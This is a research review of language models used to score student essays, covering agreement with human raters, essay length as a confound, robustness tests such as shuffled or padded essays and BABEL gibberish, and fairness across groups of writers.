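| Kim and colleagues, iPads in school | R² | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
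| Kim and colleagues, censorship in libraries | R² | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Huang and Wilson, grades 3–4 | QWK | 0.72 | — | 0.76 |
| Jin and colleagues, ASAP | QWK | 0.506 | 0.803 | — |

R² is the share of the variation in human marks that a scorer accounts for. Kim and colleagues used GPT-3.5 throughout. Their feature-based systems measured more than 260 properties of each essay, such as word count and emotional tone, and used tree-based algorithms trained on 80% of the marked essays to turn those measurements into marks. These systems did better than GPT-3.5 even when trained on only 5% of the iPad essays, or about 130.

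GPT-3.5 looks worse when judged by its errors than by R². Judging by the published figures, the human marks for the censorship essays had a standard deviation of about 0.78 points. GPT-3.5's error with the rubric alone was 1.22 points, so giving every essay the average mark would have been more accurate. Fine-tuning on 65 essays reduced the error to 0.87. GPT-3.5 was better than the feature-based systems at sorting the iPad essays by the opinion they expressed, with a best accuracy of 88%, compared with 81% for those systems.

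The gap had narrowed by October 2025, when Huang and Wilson presented their results. They compared GPT-4o with the current version of PEG, which uses more than 800 features and was trained on earlier essays by students in the same grades. GPT-4o with five examples came within 0.04 of PEG. Two human raters agreed at 0.91, though only 57 essays had a second rating.

In Jin and colleagues' 2026 results, the gap on ASAP between models given only instructions and fine-tuned models was still large. The best model given only instructions was Qwen3.7-Max, and the fine-tuned scorer was Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model trained on other essays on the same eight prompts. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.803, almost equal to the 0.805 Uto estimated for a model as accurate as one human rater. On ASAP 2.0, fine-tuned models have reached 0.78 to 0.80, according to *Close in Order*, while the best prompted model in *LLM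 Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Llama 3.1 70B, reached about 0.6.

Newer models are not reliably better at this task. In *Close in Order*, agreement fell from 0.604 for GLM-5.2 to 0.499 for its successor, GLM-5.3. It also fell from one MiniMax model to the next, though it rose between two versions of Kimi. Mathew and colleagues found no steady improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini. Models have improved quickly at other tasks, but this one requires reproducing the habits of particular raters, which a model doesn't learn by becoming more capable in general.

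The strongest closed models may be an exception. On the first 50 essays of the same sample, with no examples, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the level of agreement between human raters. The best open-weight model on those essays reached 0.610. With so few essays the intervals are wide (0.59 to 0.85 for Fable), so these results are not reliable, but they are a good reason to run the closed models on the whole sample.

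Fine-tuning is the most accurate option if thousands of marked essays on the same prompt exist, but fewer can still help. *Close in Order* cites a 2026 study in which Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, reached 0.70 on TOEFL11 after light fine-tuning on 480 essays.

Researchers with no marked essays should at least compare their model with a simple formula. One from Choi and colleagues, which combined only length, the number of different words and a measure of grammatical errors, reached 0.56 on ASAP and 0.58 on TOEFL11.

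### The research synthesis of 2025

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) synthesizes 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 in which a language model scored essays and the researchers reported a measure of agreement with human raters. Agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies, GPT-3.5 in 22, Claude in five and Gemini in three. The essays were in English in 53 studies, and only three studies clearly focused on elementary school children.

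Li and colleagues recorded QWK for 38 studies and a correlation for 22. Most of the QWK values were above 0.30, and the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because some studies reported only their best result while others gave an average or a range.

Results also varied widely within single studies. In one from 2024, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, instructions and corpus. This is some evidence that the choice of set-up can matter as much as the differences between studies.

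Li and colleagues suggest that the spread may arise because the studies covered different languages, ages and kinds of writing, and used different models, rubrics and measures. Some of the human marks may also have been unreliable. Agreement tended to be higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, with detailed rubrics and examples, and on standard corpora such as ASAP. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these are only impressions, which they did not test statistically.

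They planned to record whether each study fine-tuned its model, but dropped the question because the papers were often unclear. This is a serious gap because fine-tuning makes a large difference on ASAP. The highest value, 0.97, comes from Oketch and colleagues, and pooling essay prompts could explain it. The lowest, 0.00, comes from a 2025 study of GPT-4 on a local placement test.

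## Checking what the scores respond to

A model can agree closely with human raters without judging the quality of the writing. Testing specialists distinguish reliability, how consistently a test measures something, from validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to. A high QWK shows that a model's marks are consistent with the raters', but not which properties of the essays led to those marks.

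Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares scoring essays by surface features to judging how well read people are by the size of their home libraries. Someone with a large library is probably well read, but anyone can buy books, and interior decorators order them by the foot. Long words, long paragraphs and a high word count also tend to accompany good writing. A program that only counts these features will agree with human raters until students learn to produce them without writing well.

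### Essay length

Length predicts marks best when students write quickly about something they have not prepared. A student with more ideas and better command of the language writes more in 25 minutes, and these tests usually set no word limit. The tests became short partly to make marking more reliable. Early twentieth-century American entrance exams gave students an hour and a choice of questions, and raters' marks were very inconsistent. After the Second World War, testers got raters to agree by setting a single essay prompt, using a holistic rubric and cutting the time.

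Perelman's *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* combines figures from College Board reports and his own tests at MIT. Length accounted for 40–60% of the variation in marks on 25-minute essays, about 20% when students had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. In a study of untimed psychology essays with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7%. These figures come from different students and tasks, so time may not explain the whole decline. A word limit also makes essays more similar in length, which by itself weakens the correlation between length and marks.

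Length predicts human marks in ASAP 2.0 about as well as it does in the short tests. The rank correlation between the two is 0.73, or 0.53 when squared, which is within Perelman's range for 25-minute essays. This is why length alone, once calibrated, beat the three best open-weight models on that corpus. Any comparison should include this length-only baseline and give the models the same marked essays for calibration.

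A model that loses to the baseline may still be judging something that length misses. Partial correlation measures this by removing the part of the agreement that length can explain:

r(model, human | length) = (r_mh − r_ml × r_hl) / √((1 − r_ml²)(1 − r_hl²))

Here r_mh is the correlation between model and human marks, and r_ml and r_hl are the correlations of each with essay length. The median values in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* are 0.53, 0.42 and 0.73, which give a partial correlation of 0.223 / 0.620 = 0.36. A scorer that used length plus random noise would get about 0. All 18 open-weight models had values between 0.20 and 0.46.

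Comparing essays of similar length is easier to explain to a non-specialist. The researcher sorts the essays by length, divides them into five equal groups, and calculates the average error and the agreement within each group. In the ASAP 2.0 sample, the average human mark rose from 1.88 in the shortest group (up to 234 words) to 4.07 in the longest (478 words or more), while the models' marks rose much less. Agreement is usually lower within a group than overall because the marks vary less, so a fair comparison is with other scorers or raters on the same group.

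Length also helps to explain why models do better on some essay prompts than on others.

| ASAP 2.0 prompt | Length and human marks | Length and model marks | Median QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-free cities | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Electoral College | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Seagoing Cowboys | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Facial action coding | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Face on Mars | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
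| Exploring Venus | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Driverless cars | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

*Close in Order* concludes that models agree best with raters where human marks depend least on length. Its calculation supports a slightly different claim, that agreement is higher where model scores and human marks correlate with length to a similar degree. The gap between those two correlations had a rank correlation of −0.86 with QWK across the seven prompts. On the prompt about facial action coding, human marks followed length more closely than on any other prompt, yet agreement was in the middle of the range. A low QWK on these essays may therefore partly mean that a model's scores depend less on length than the raters' marks did, which is not obviously a fault.

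### Changing an essay and marking it again

Longer essays are usually better developed too, so correlations can't show which property raised the score. To find out, a researcher can change one property of each essay, have the model mark both versions, and average the differences. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) collects changes of this kind, such as shuffling sentences or replacing words with near-synonyms that don't fit. For example, "a happy man" becomes a grinning man, and "a simple life" becomes a bare one.

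Marking the unchanged essays twice shows how much the marks vary by chance. The sample also needs enough essays from the middle and top of the scale, since an essay with the lowest mark can't score any lower. The researcher should decide beforehand how the marks should respond to each change, because that depends on the rubric. Added spelling mistakes should lower the mark on the letter about computers, but not on ASAP's question about airships, where the raters ignored the quality of the writing.

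Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, made eight such changes to learners' essays from TOEFL11 and ELLIPSE. They compared BERT-type scorers fine-tuned on human marks with language models prompted with instructions. For seven of the eight, the table gives the average change in mark on TOEFL11, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Change | Fine-tuned BERT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
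| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Words misspelled | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Words swapped within sentences | −1.26 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| Harder words and sentences | +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Simpler words and sentences | −0.69 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
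| QWK with human marks, unchanged essays | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

BERT agreed with the raters far better than the large language models did, but it gave an essay almost the same mark when its sentences were put in random order. The large language models lowered their marks for the shuffled essays. BERT was trained only on essays in their original order, which did little to teach it that order matters. Wang and colleagues conclude that higher agreement does not necessarily mean better alignment with the rubric, and this table is good evidence for that.

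The language models' response to shuffling was still weak. GPT-4 took off 0.29 points when sentences were shuffled across the whole essay and 0.80 when 30% of the words in half of the sentences were misspelled. A teacher would probably be more bothered by the shuffling. In a separate test, annotators saw GPT-4's written feedback on the original and altered versions without seeing the essays. They detected the change in 68% of the pairs with misspellings, but in only 20% of the pairs with sentences shuffled across the essay.

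Older scorers also failed when researchers added shuffled or off-topic essays to the test set. *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* (2019) tested shuffled copies of ASAP essays and, separately, essays written for other prompts. A neural scorer's agreement was only 0.119 when the shuffled essays were added and 0.169 when the off-topic ones were, and a feature-based scorer did about as badly (0.128 and 0.178). To address this, the paper scored coherence and relevance to the prompt separately.

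Repeating text is the simplest way to inflate a mark. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, tested a scorer built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and found it highly susceptible to duplicated text. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, report that the average gain was 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6.

Walsh and Ivan tried the same trick, among others, on a newer scorer that marks short answers to questions about workplace and student dilemmas, such as how two friends leading a group project should settle a quarrel over deadlines. GPT-5 models extract features from each answer, and a regression trained on human marks converts the features into a mark from 1 to 5. The 545 test answers had an average length of 54 words and an average mark of 3.11.

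| Change | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Answer repeated in full | 2.82 |
| Scenario restated at the end (77% longer) | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about a respectful approach added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 |
| 40% of characters altered | 2.24 |
| Answer moved to a question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding barely raised the score, and repetition lowered it. Answers submitted to the wrong question scored much lower, although about two-thirds of those moved to a question on a different skill still got more than the minimum. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and the results cover one system, whose regression may be partly responsible for them. Doubling a 54-word answer is also a milder test than doubling a 350-word essay.

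The scorer barely reacted to spelling, and one answer kept its mark of 4.6 after a rewrite lowered its reading level from grade 11.7 to grade 2.5. These results are correct for a test of judgment but would be a serious fault in a writing test.

### Nonsense with impressive words

Perelman's best-known criticism used meaningless essays. In 2014, he and three students from MIT and Harvard built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking gibberish. One sentence reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." All four scoring programs the team could access gave the essays high marks.

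Perelman then paid for practice versions of the GRE writing test, which e-rater marked, and submitted 38 BABEL essays. All of them got at least a 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Of those 16, all but two had between 950 and 999 words, just under the limit of 1,000. E-rater at the time measured vocabulary by how long and how rare the words were, and development by the average length of the parts of the essay. BABEL supplied plenty of both. (Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated scoring, reported that early programs gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.)

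Researchers at ETS replied in 2018 with a detector that flags BABEL essays. Perelman answered that the detector was unnecessary because students can't run BABEL in an exam room. But they can memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs, and coaching companies teach them to. Perelman also noted that a newer e-rater still gave the flagged essays mostly 3s and 4s on GRE-like tasks, and almost entirely 5s on what was probably a TOEFL task. In ETS's favor, an earlier study of its own found that replacing 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones raised scores only modestly. But that is ten words in a 200-word essay, and a determined student could replace more.

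A current language model would probably recognize the pendulum sentence as nonsense, but it is more likely to overrate inflated prose that makes sense. For the "harder words" test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite essays with more advanced vocabulary and syntax. One student's "open my own personal store" became "inaugurate my own boutique". Llama 3 70B scored these rewrites 1.19 points higher than the originals on TOEFL11 and 1.63 points higher on ELLIPSE.

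Wang and colleagues count a higher mark as the expected response, because the rubrics of the major English tests reward a broad vocabulary. Perelman would count it as the fault he complained about, because style guides have long told writers to prefer the short word. Both readings are reasonable, depending on whether the test is meant to measure a learner's range of vocabulary or a writer's clarity. Either way, a jump of 1.63 points on a five-point scale for the same ideas is hard to defend.

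### Whether the rubric controls the mark

A model given a rubric might still form one general impression and ignore the separate criteria. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked inside 25 open-weight models, with 0.13 to 10.3 billion parameters, for evidence of whether this happens. All were base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The models marked 75 responses to a Taiwanese test of college students' English with short-answer, email and essay tasks. The official rubric has six criteria, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion.

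The study had three stages:

1. **Reading the mark.** At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers trained a simple regression to predict the human mark from these numbers.
2. **Finding a direction for each criterion.** Llama 3.3 70B rewrote strong responses to make them worse on one criterion only, for example by breaking the grammar. The average difference between the activations for the good and the damaged versions gives a direction for that criterion.
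3. **Steering.** The researchers added a direction to the activations while the model marked a damaged response, and measured how far the mark moved.

If the model applied the criteria separately, the grammar direction should help a response with damaged grammar much more than the vocabulary direction does.

The regression predicted human marks well for the essay task, with an average R² of 0.77 at the best layer, and less well for the short answers (0.43). The criteria had partly distinct directions in the two longer tasks. Steering along five of the six directions raised the mark, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. But the matching direction raised it by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of the effect. Huang and colleagues describe the directions as different ways to move one shared control. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect, and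 the direction for the relevance of the argument had no detectable effect.

The shared control may arise because the models merge criteria that the test treats as separate, or because they reproduce the halo effect, in which a human rater's overall impression of an essay influences every trait score. The 75 responses had only overall human marks, so the study can't distinguish these explanations.

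It is also unclear how far the result extends to the scorers people use. The median correlation between the models' own marks and the human marks was 0.41, so most of these models were poor scorers. The seven best, with correlations of at least 0.6, showed the same pattern, but none reached 0.8. Instruction-tuned and much larger models may behave differently. The directions are based on only 26 original responses, and damaging a response on one criterion can also damage it on another. For instance, a response with added spelling mistakes also lost some capital letters.

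Every model received the same scoring instructions, so the study can't show how changing the rubric affects scores. There is little evidence on this question. More detailed rubrics did not reliably improve agreement in Yoshida's TOEFL11 experiment, and Mathew and colleagues found that rewording the instructions left the order of the essays much the same. Both results suggest that much of a model's scoring standard is independent of the instructions.

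Walsh and Ivan, by contrast, found that the criteria affected the mark when answers were scored against a different question. The same answers averaged 2.38 when the new question had the original criteria and 1.69 when it had different ones. But the scoring system had separate features for each skill, which a model that simply reads a rubric does not have.

A stronger test would change both the rubric and the essay. The researcher could tell the model to ignore spelling, then compare its marks for clean and misspelled versions of the same essay. If the misspelled versions still lost 0.8 points, the model would not be following the rubric. A simpler test is to remove the rubric. If the marks hardly change, the model was probably applying its own standards for a good essay.

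Studies of which essay features affect a model's scores can suggest what the model treats as good writing. Mathew and colleagues compared GPT and Llama marks with essay length, readability and the errors found by a grammar checker. The models overrated short, underdeveloped essays that were readable and addressed the prompt. They also marked down strong essays and mentioned minor errors in their feedback. The checker found at least one error, most often in spelling, in every essay that human raters gave the top mark, so the raters evidently tolerated some errors.

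The evidence about minor errors is weaker than it looks because models avoid the top of the scale. They would mark strong essays down whatever the spelling, and their comments on errors might only be a justification. Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that errors matter, since correcting them without changing the content raised GPT-4's score by 0.92 points. The same corrections raised the score from BERT, which had learned from the raters' marks, by 1.03, so errors probably mattered about as much to the TOEFL raters.

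### The raters' own habits

Defenders of automated scoring reply that human raters have the same weaknesses. Raters' marks correlate closely with essay length, and a 2018 study that Walsh and Ivan cite found that trained raters gave texts with spelling errors very different marks from corrected ones. A program fitted to human marks reproduces these patterns. Some developers argue that a program with well-chosen features could produce more valid scores than raters, whom they consider unreliable and sometimes capricious. Li and colleagues' synthesis used agreement with raters as the standard while acknowledging that raters often disagree with each other.

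This is a fair answer to anyone who cites a high correlation with length as proof that machines can't mark, but a poor one to the evidence from the altered essays, because raters who reward long essays do not necessarily reward padding. Perelman describes readers at Brooklyn College who noticed a batch of placement essays with "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. They recognized the writing as coached, whereas a program that counts connecting words would have rewarded it.

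The defense also fits current language models less well than it fitted e-rater. On ASAP 2.0, the open-weight models' scores tracked length much less than the raters' scores did. If the raters were overrating length, those models agreed less with the raters because they were scoring more accurately. *Close in Order* allows for this possibility, but settling it requires having people mark some altered essays too. If trained raters take 1.5 points off an essay with shuffled sentences and GPT-4 takes off 0.3, the fault is the model's. If the raters also take off 0.3, the model has reproduced their scoring, and the rubric or the raters' training should be examined.

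### What to report beside the agreement figures

- The QWK of a length-only scorer, calibrated on the same marked essays as the models.
- Each model's correlation with human marks after controlling for length, and its average error in each of five length groups.
- The average change in mark, with a confidence interval, when essays have their sentences shuffled, their text repeated, their errors corrected or their vocabulary inflated, and when they answer a different prompt.
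- The change in mark when the model scores the same unaltered essays twice.
- Human marks for at least fifty of the altered essays, from raters who do not know which ones are altered.
- The marks each model gives with the rubric removed, and with one criterion reversed or excluded.

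## Testing fairness across groups of writers

A scorer can agree closely with human raters overall and still mark some groups of students too harshly. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (Debelak and Ziegler, 2026) quotes the American testing profession's definition of fairness. A fair test does not help or harm people "because of characteristics irrelevant to the intended construct", meaning the ability the test is supposed to measure. In a writing test, gender and family income are plainly irrelevant. First language is a harder case because it affects grammar and word choice, which most rubrics reward.

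### Average marks and scoring errors

Fairness tests check whether the average scoring error differs between groups of writers. An essay's scoring error is the model's mark minus the human mark. A difference in average error is not the same as a difference in average marks, as an example with four essays in each group shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 3, 4, 4, 5 (average 4) | 2, 3, 3, 4 (average 3) |
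| First model's marks | 3, 5, 3, 5 (average 4) | 2, 4, 2, 4 (average 3) |
| First model's average error | 0 | 0 |
| Second model's marks | 3, 5, 3, 5 (average 4) | 2, 3, 2, 3 (average 2.5) |
| Second model's average error | 0 | −0.5 |

The raters gave group A an average score of 4 and group B an average of 3. The first model also scores group B a full point lower than group A, so it shows no scoring bias relative to the raters. The second model scores group B another half point lower, and only that half point is scoring bias. Equal averages don't show that a model is fair, because a model that averaged 3.5 for both groups would score group A half a point lower than the raters did and group B half a point higher.

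*Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares groups' average marks. GPT-4o marked about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays that are not in the public release. On average, it marked Black students 0.71 standard deviations lower than Asian and Pacific Islander students. The human raters also gave Black students lower marks, so this gap alone is not evidence of scoring error.

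Burleigh and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's average with the raters' average for each group, which comes closer to testing fairness, and called the differences small. But they counted a difference as practically important only if it was at least half a standard deviation. They also tested each group separately, which doesn't show whether the errors differ between groups. They suggest comparing students whose work is equally good.

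### The measures and how many essays they need

Researchers can calculate the standardized mean difference separately for each group. In the example, the human marks on all eight essays have a standard deviation of 0.87, so the second model's figure for group B is −0.58. Some researchers divide by each group's own standard deviation, which would make it −0.71. Using the same divisor for every group makes the figures easier to compare.

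This measure can also suggest bias when a model treats everyone alike, because models avoid both ends of the scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, each extra point from the raters corresponded to only about 0.37 more from the open-weight models. If such a model marks two groups whose human averages are 0.67 points apart, the income gap in PERSUADE, the stronger group's lead shrinks by about 0.42 points, even if the model judges only quality.

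Regression removes this effect by comparing essays with the same human mark:

error = a + b × group + c × human mark

The variable "group" is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The coefficient c accounts for the narrowing, and b is the remaining difference in error between the groups. Analysis of variance extends the comparison to several groups and can also hold the human mark constant. A significant result shows only that at least one group differs, so pairwise comparisons are needed to find which groups differ, with a correction for the number of comparisons.

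Huang and Wilson show that the choice of measure can reverse the result of a fairness test. They compared scoring errors for English learners and other students by squared error, by absolute error, and by how much adding group membership improved a regression that already included the human mark. On the total score, PEG's errors were significantly larger for English learners on the first two measures but not on the third. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse pattern. Squared and absolute errors measure only the size of the errors, so a scorer that is often too high and equally often too low for one group does badly on both without favoring either group. A study that reports a single measure should report the signed error with the human mark held constant.

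Sample size matters more than most of these choices. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a researcher needs about 1,000 essays in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 points, and about 250 for a gap of 0.2. The smallest group limits the size of the gap a study can detect, and in PERSUADE only about 130 essays are by Native American students.

Small samples are a bigger problem when comparing groups at the same human mark, because both groups need essays at every mark. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses short answers from a California science test. For the median question, under 4% of English learners' answers earned the top mark, and an ordinary split of the data would leave three or fewer of those answers in the test set.

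### An early test on PERSUADE

Kwako and Ormerod (*Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, 2024) fine-tuned XLNet, a 2019 language model that can read long texts, on PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. Its pooled QWK was 0.864. They weighted the essays so that the groups had the same spread of human marks, then compared XLNet's marks between groups.

Among essays with the same human mark, XLNet scored girls' essays 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys', and Black students' essays 0.07 lower than White students'. Both differences were statistically significant and ran in the same direction as the gaps in the human marks, so XLNet slightly widened those gaps. Kwako and Ormerod point out that even small differences affect many students in a large exam, and can keep some of them from getting a diploma.

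They also tested whether a simple classifier could identify a writer's group from XLNet's internal numbers. For nearly every prompt and group, it did little better than chance (a kappa below 0.4). The exception was English-learner status on the prompt about distance learning, where kappa was 0.75. That result shows that the information is present in XLNet, but not that XLNet uses it to score essays.

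### Why "no significant difference" is not equal treatment

Kwako and Ormerod also found that low-income students and English learners each received scores 0.10 standard deviations lower than other students with the same human marks. These gaps were larger than the two statistically significant gaps but were not significant. A gap several times its standard error could still fall short of significance, presumably because the essays came from only about a dozen prompts and the researchers corrected for the many comparisons. A reader who took "not significant" to mean "no bias" would worry about gender but overlook the larger income gap.

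Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test can show that the gap between groups is small enough to ignore. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely inside the margin.

Take a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. XLNet's gender gap was 0.06 with a standard error of 0.01, which gives an interval of about 0.04 to 0.08, so it passes. The gap for English learners was −0.10 with a standard error of 0.04. Its interval runs from about −0.17 to −0.03, so it fails. The gender gap is real but small enough to accept, while the data leave open a gap for English learners that might not be. (With so few prompts, the true intervals are somewhat wider.)

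The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results and should base it on how the marks will be used, for example on how many students a shift of that size would move across a pass mark. Equivalence tests also need large samples. With the same error spread as before, showing that two groups are within 0.1 points of each other takes about 1,100 essays per group, even if the true gap is zero.

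Studies still count non-significant results as evidence of fairness. In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ch'ng and Chua (2026) trained a small model on ASAP 2.0, once with the essays alone and once with each student's race, gender, income, disability and English-learner status added to the text. Adding these details lowered QWK from 0.727 to 0.656, which is a good reason to leave them out of the scoring instructions.

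They also compared errors between groups in 19 tests and reported parity in 15 for the plain model and 12 for the other. Small samples tend to raise such counts, because a test with few essays rarely detects a difference. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (December 2025) proposes a method that works better with small groups.

### How noise in the human marks can look like bias

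Comparing essays with the same human mark can make even a perfect scorer look biased, because raters make random errors. Suppose a rater gives a 4 to one essay from a group that averages 4 and to another from a group that averages 3. The second essay is more likely to have been marked too high. Among essays with the same human mark, a scorer that always gives the mark an essay deserves will therefore give slightly lower marks on average to those from the lower-scoring group, and this difference will appear as bias in the regression.

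The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the human marks (ρ), the share of their variance that reflects real differences in quality:

spurious gap = (1 − ρ) × difference between the groups' average marks

In PERSUADE, the agreement between two raters is 0.745. If the final mark is about as reliable as an average of two ratings, ρ is about 0.85. The table applies the formula to the average marks that Kwako and Ormerod report for the whole corpus. The last two columns are comparable if the marks have a standard deviation of about one point.

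| Comparison | Gap in human marks (points) | XLNet's gap at equal human marks (standard deviations) | Gap a perfect scorer would show (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Black and White students | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic and White students | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Asian and White students | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Low-income and other students | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
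| English learners and others | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Students with and without disabilities | −0.61 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Most of XLNet's gaps are about as large as rater noise alone would produce. This doesn't show that XLNet is fair, and it is not a perfect scorer, but the gaps for income and English learners are little evidence that it is unfair. The gap for Asian students is the clearest exception. They wrote the longest essays, averaging 504 words compared with 427 for White students, so XLNet may have scored essays higher for being longer.

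A researcher can also take essays that the model marked the same and compare their human marks. Debelak and Ziegler describe the two ideas behind these comparisons. Separation means that people with the same true ability get the same marks on average, whatever their group. Sufficiency means that people with the same mark have the same true ability on average, again in every group. Matching on the model's marks distorts the comparison in the opposite direction from matching on human marks, because an inaccurate model will seem too generous to the lower-scoring group. It is sensible to report both comparisons, and to take a gap seriously if it disadvantages the same group in both.

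### Results for newer models

Scorers can differ in which groups they disadvantage, even on the same corpus. According to The Hechinger Report, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS compared GPT-4o's marks with human marks on 13,121 PERSUADE essays. GPT-4o marked lower overall, and gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that raters had marked 5. The gap was slightly larger for essays by Asian American students. FutureEd reported that the researchers considered this extra penalty too substantial to ignore. XLNet had favored Asian students on the same corpus. If Asian American students wrote a disproportionate share of the essays that raters marked 5 or 6, part of the penalty could come from GPT-4o's tendency to give fewer high marks than the raters did.

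Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked whether GPT-4o can infer a writer's demographics from an essay and whether this ability is linked to its scoring errors. They used six PERSUADE prompts that don't rely on source texts. In separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, and scored the essay using three examples.

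GPT-4o gave no guess of the writer's gender for about nine essays in ten. It nearly always guessed the writer's language background and was right 82% of the time on average. But always answering "native" would have been right for 93% to 97% of the essays on five of the six prompts. GPT-4o was more accurate than that only on the distance learning prompt, by 86% to 75%.

There was little sign of gender bias in the marks, but Yang and colleagues conclude that the scoring error for non-native writers grows when GPT-4o recognizes them as non-native. The evidence for this is weak because the distance learning prompt supplied 374 of the 561 non-native writers, and the other prompts had only 26 to 60 each. With 26 non-native and 849 native writers, and the same error spread as before, the estimated gap is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way.

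A simpler explanation is that learner errors could have affected the mark directly, without any guess about the writer, since the writers whom GPT-4o recognized were probably those with the most obvious errors. The direction of the effect is also unclear. Some baseline scoring errors in the regressions are negative, so the regressions evidently use signed errors. A positive coefficient therefore means that marks shifted in one direction, not that they became less accurate.

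Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a much larger sample of learners. He had Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays, mark all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11. None of the corpus's eight prompts appeared in the model's training set. Because the public corpus rates essays only as low, medium or high, he compared the model's finer marks among essays in the same band.

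In every band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish got higher marks than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium and 0.30 among high. The model agreed with ETS's low ratings for 66% of the essays by East Asian writers but only 48% of those by European writers, whose essays it usually moved up to medium. The number of training essays from each language group did not explain the pattern, since Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers (56 and 52) and their marks moved in opposite directions. In an earlier study that Gayed cites, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was also most lenient with German speakers.

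Gayed considers two explanations. The model may respond to features of a writer's first language that aren't in the rubric, or European writers may be better within each band, which is possible because a band such as "high" covers everything from 4 to 5. His figures fit the second explanation better. Ranking the eleven languages by how far the model's marks were above or below the band average gives almost the same order as ranking them by their share of high essays, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Hindi speakers, who are neither European nor East Asian, had many high essays and got generous marks, while Arabic speakers had few and got harsh ones.

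This evidence is inconclusive, because the order would be the same if the raters and the model both overvalued European writing habits. The newest general-purpose models in any of these studies date from 2025, so comparing current models requires new tests.

### When the raters are biased too

All the measures above treat the human marks as correct. If the raters in the earlier example with two groups of four essays had marked every essay in group B half a point too low, a model that copied their marks would have an average error of zero and look fair. A model that gave every essay the mark it deserved would have an average error of +0.5 for group B and appear to favor that group.

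Fine-tuned scorers are likely to copy human raters' biases, because they learn from the raters' marks. LaFlair et al., who describe the scoring of the Duolingo English Test, warn that raters' shared habits pass into the model. A prompted model has not learned from those raters, but it may have similar biases. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of automated feedback, cites research showing that language models favor standard academic English, as many teachers do.

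For ordinary test questions, testing programs look for differential item functioning, a difference between groups on one question among people of equal proficiency. To measure proficiency, they need other questions believed to be unbiased. PERSUADE has no such questions, and Kwako and Ormerod knew of no public dataset that did. They concede that XLNet might be fairer than the raters, even though it widened the gaps between groups in the raters' marks.

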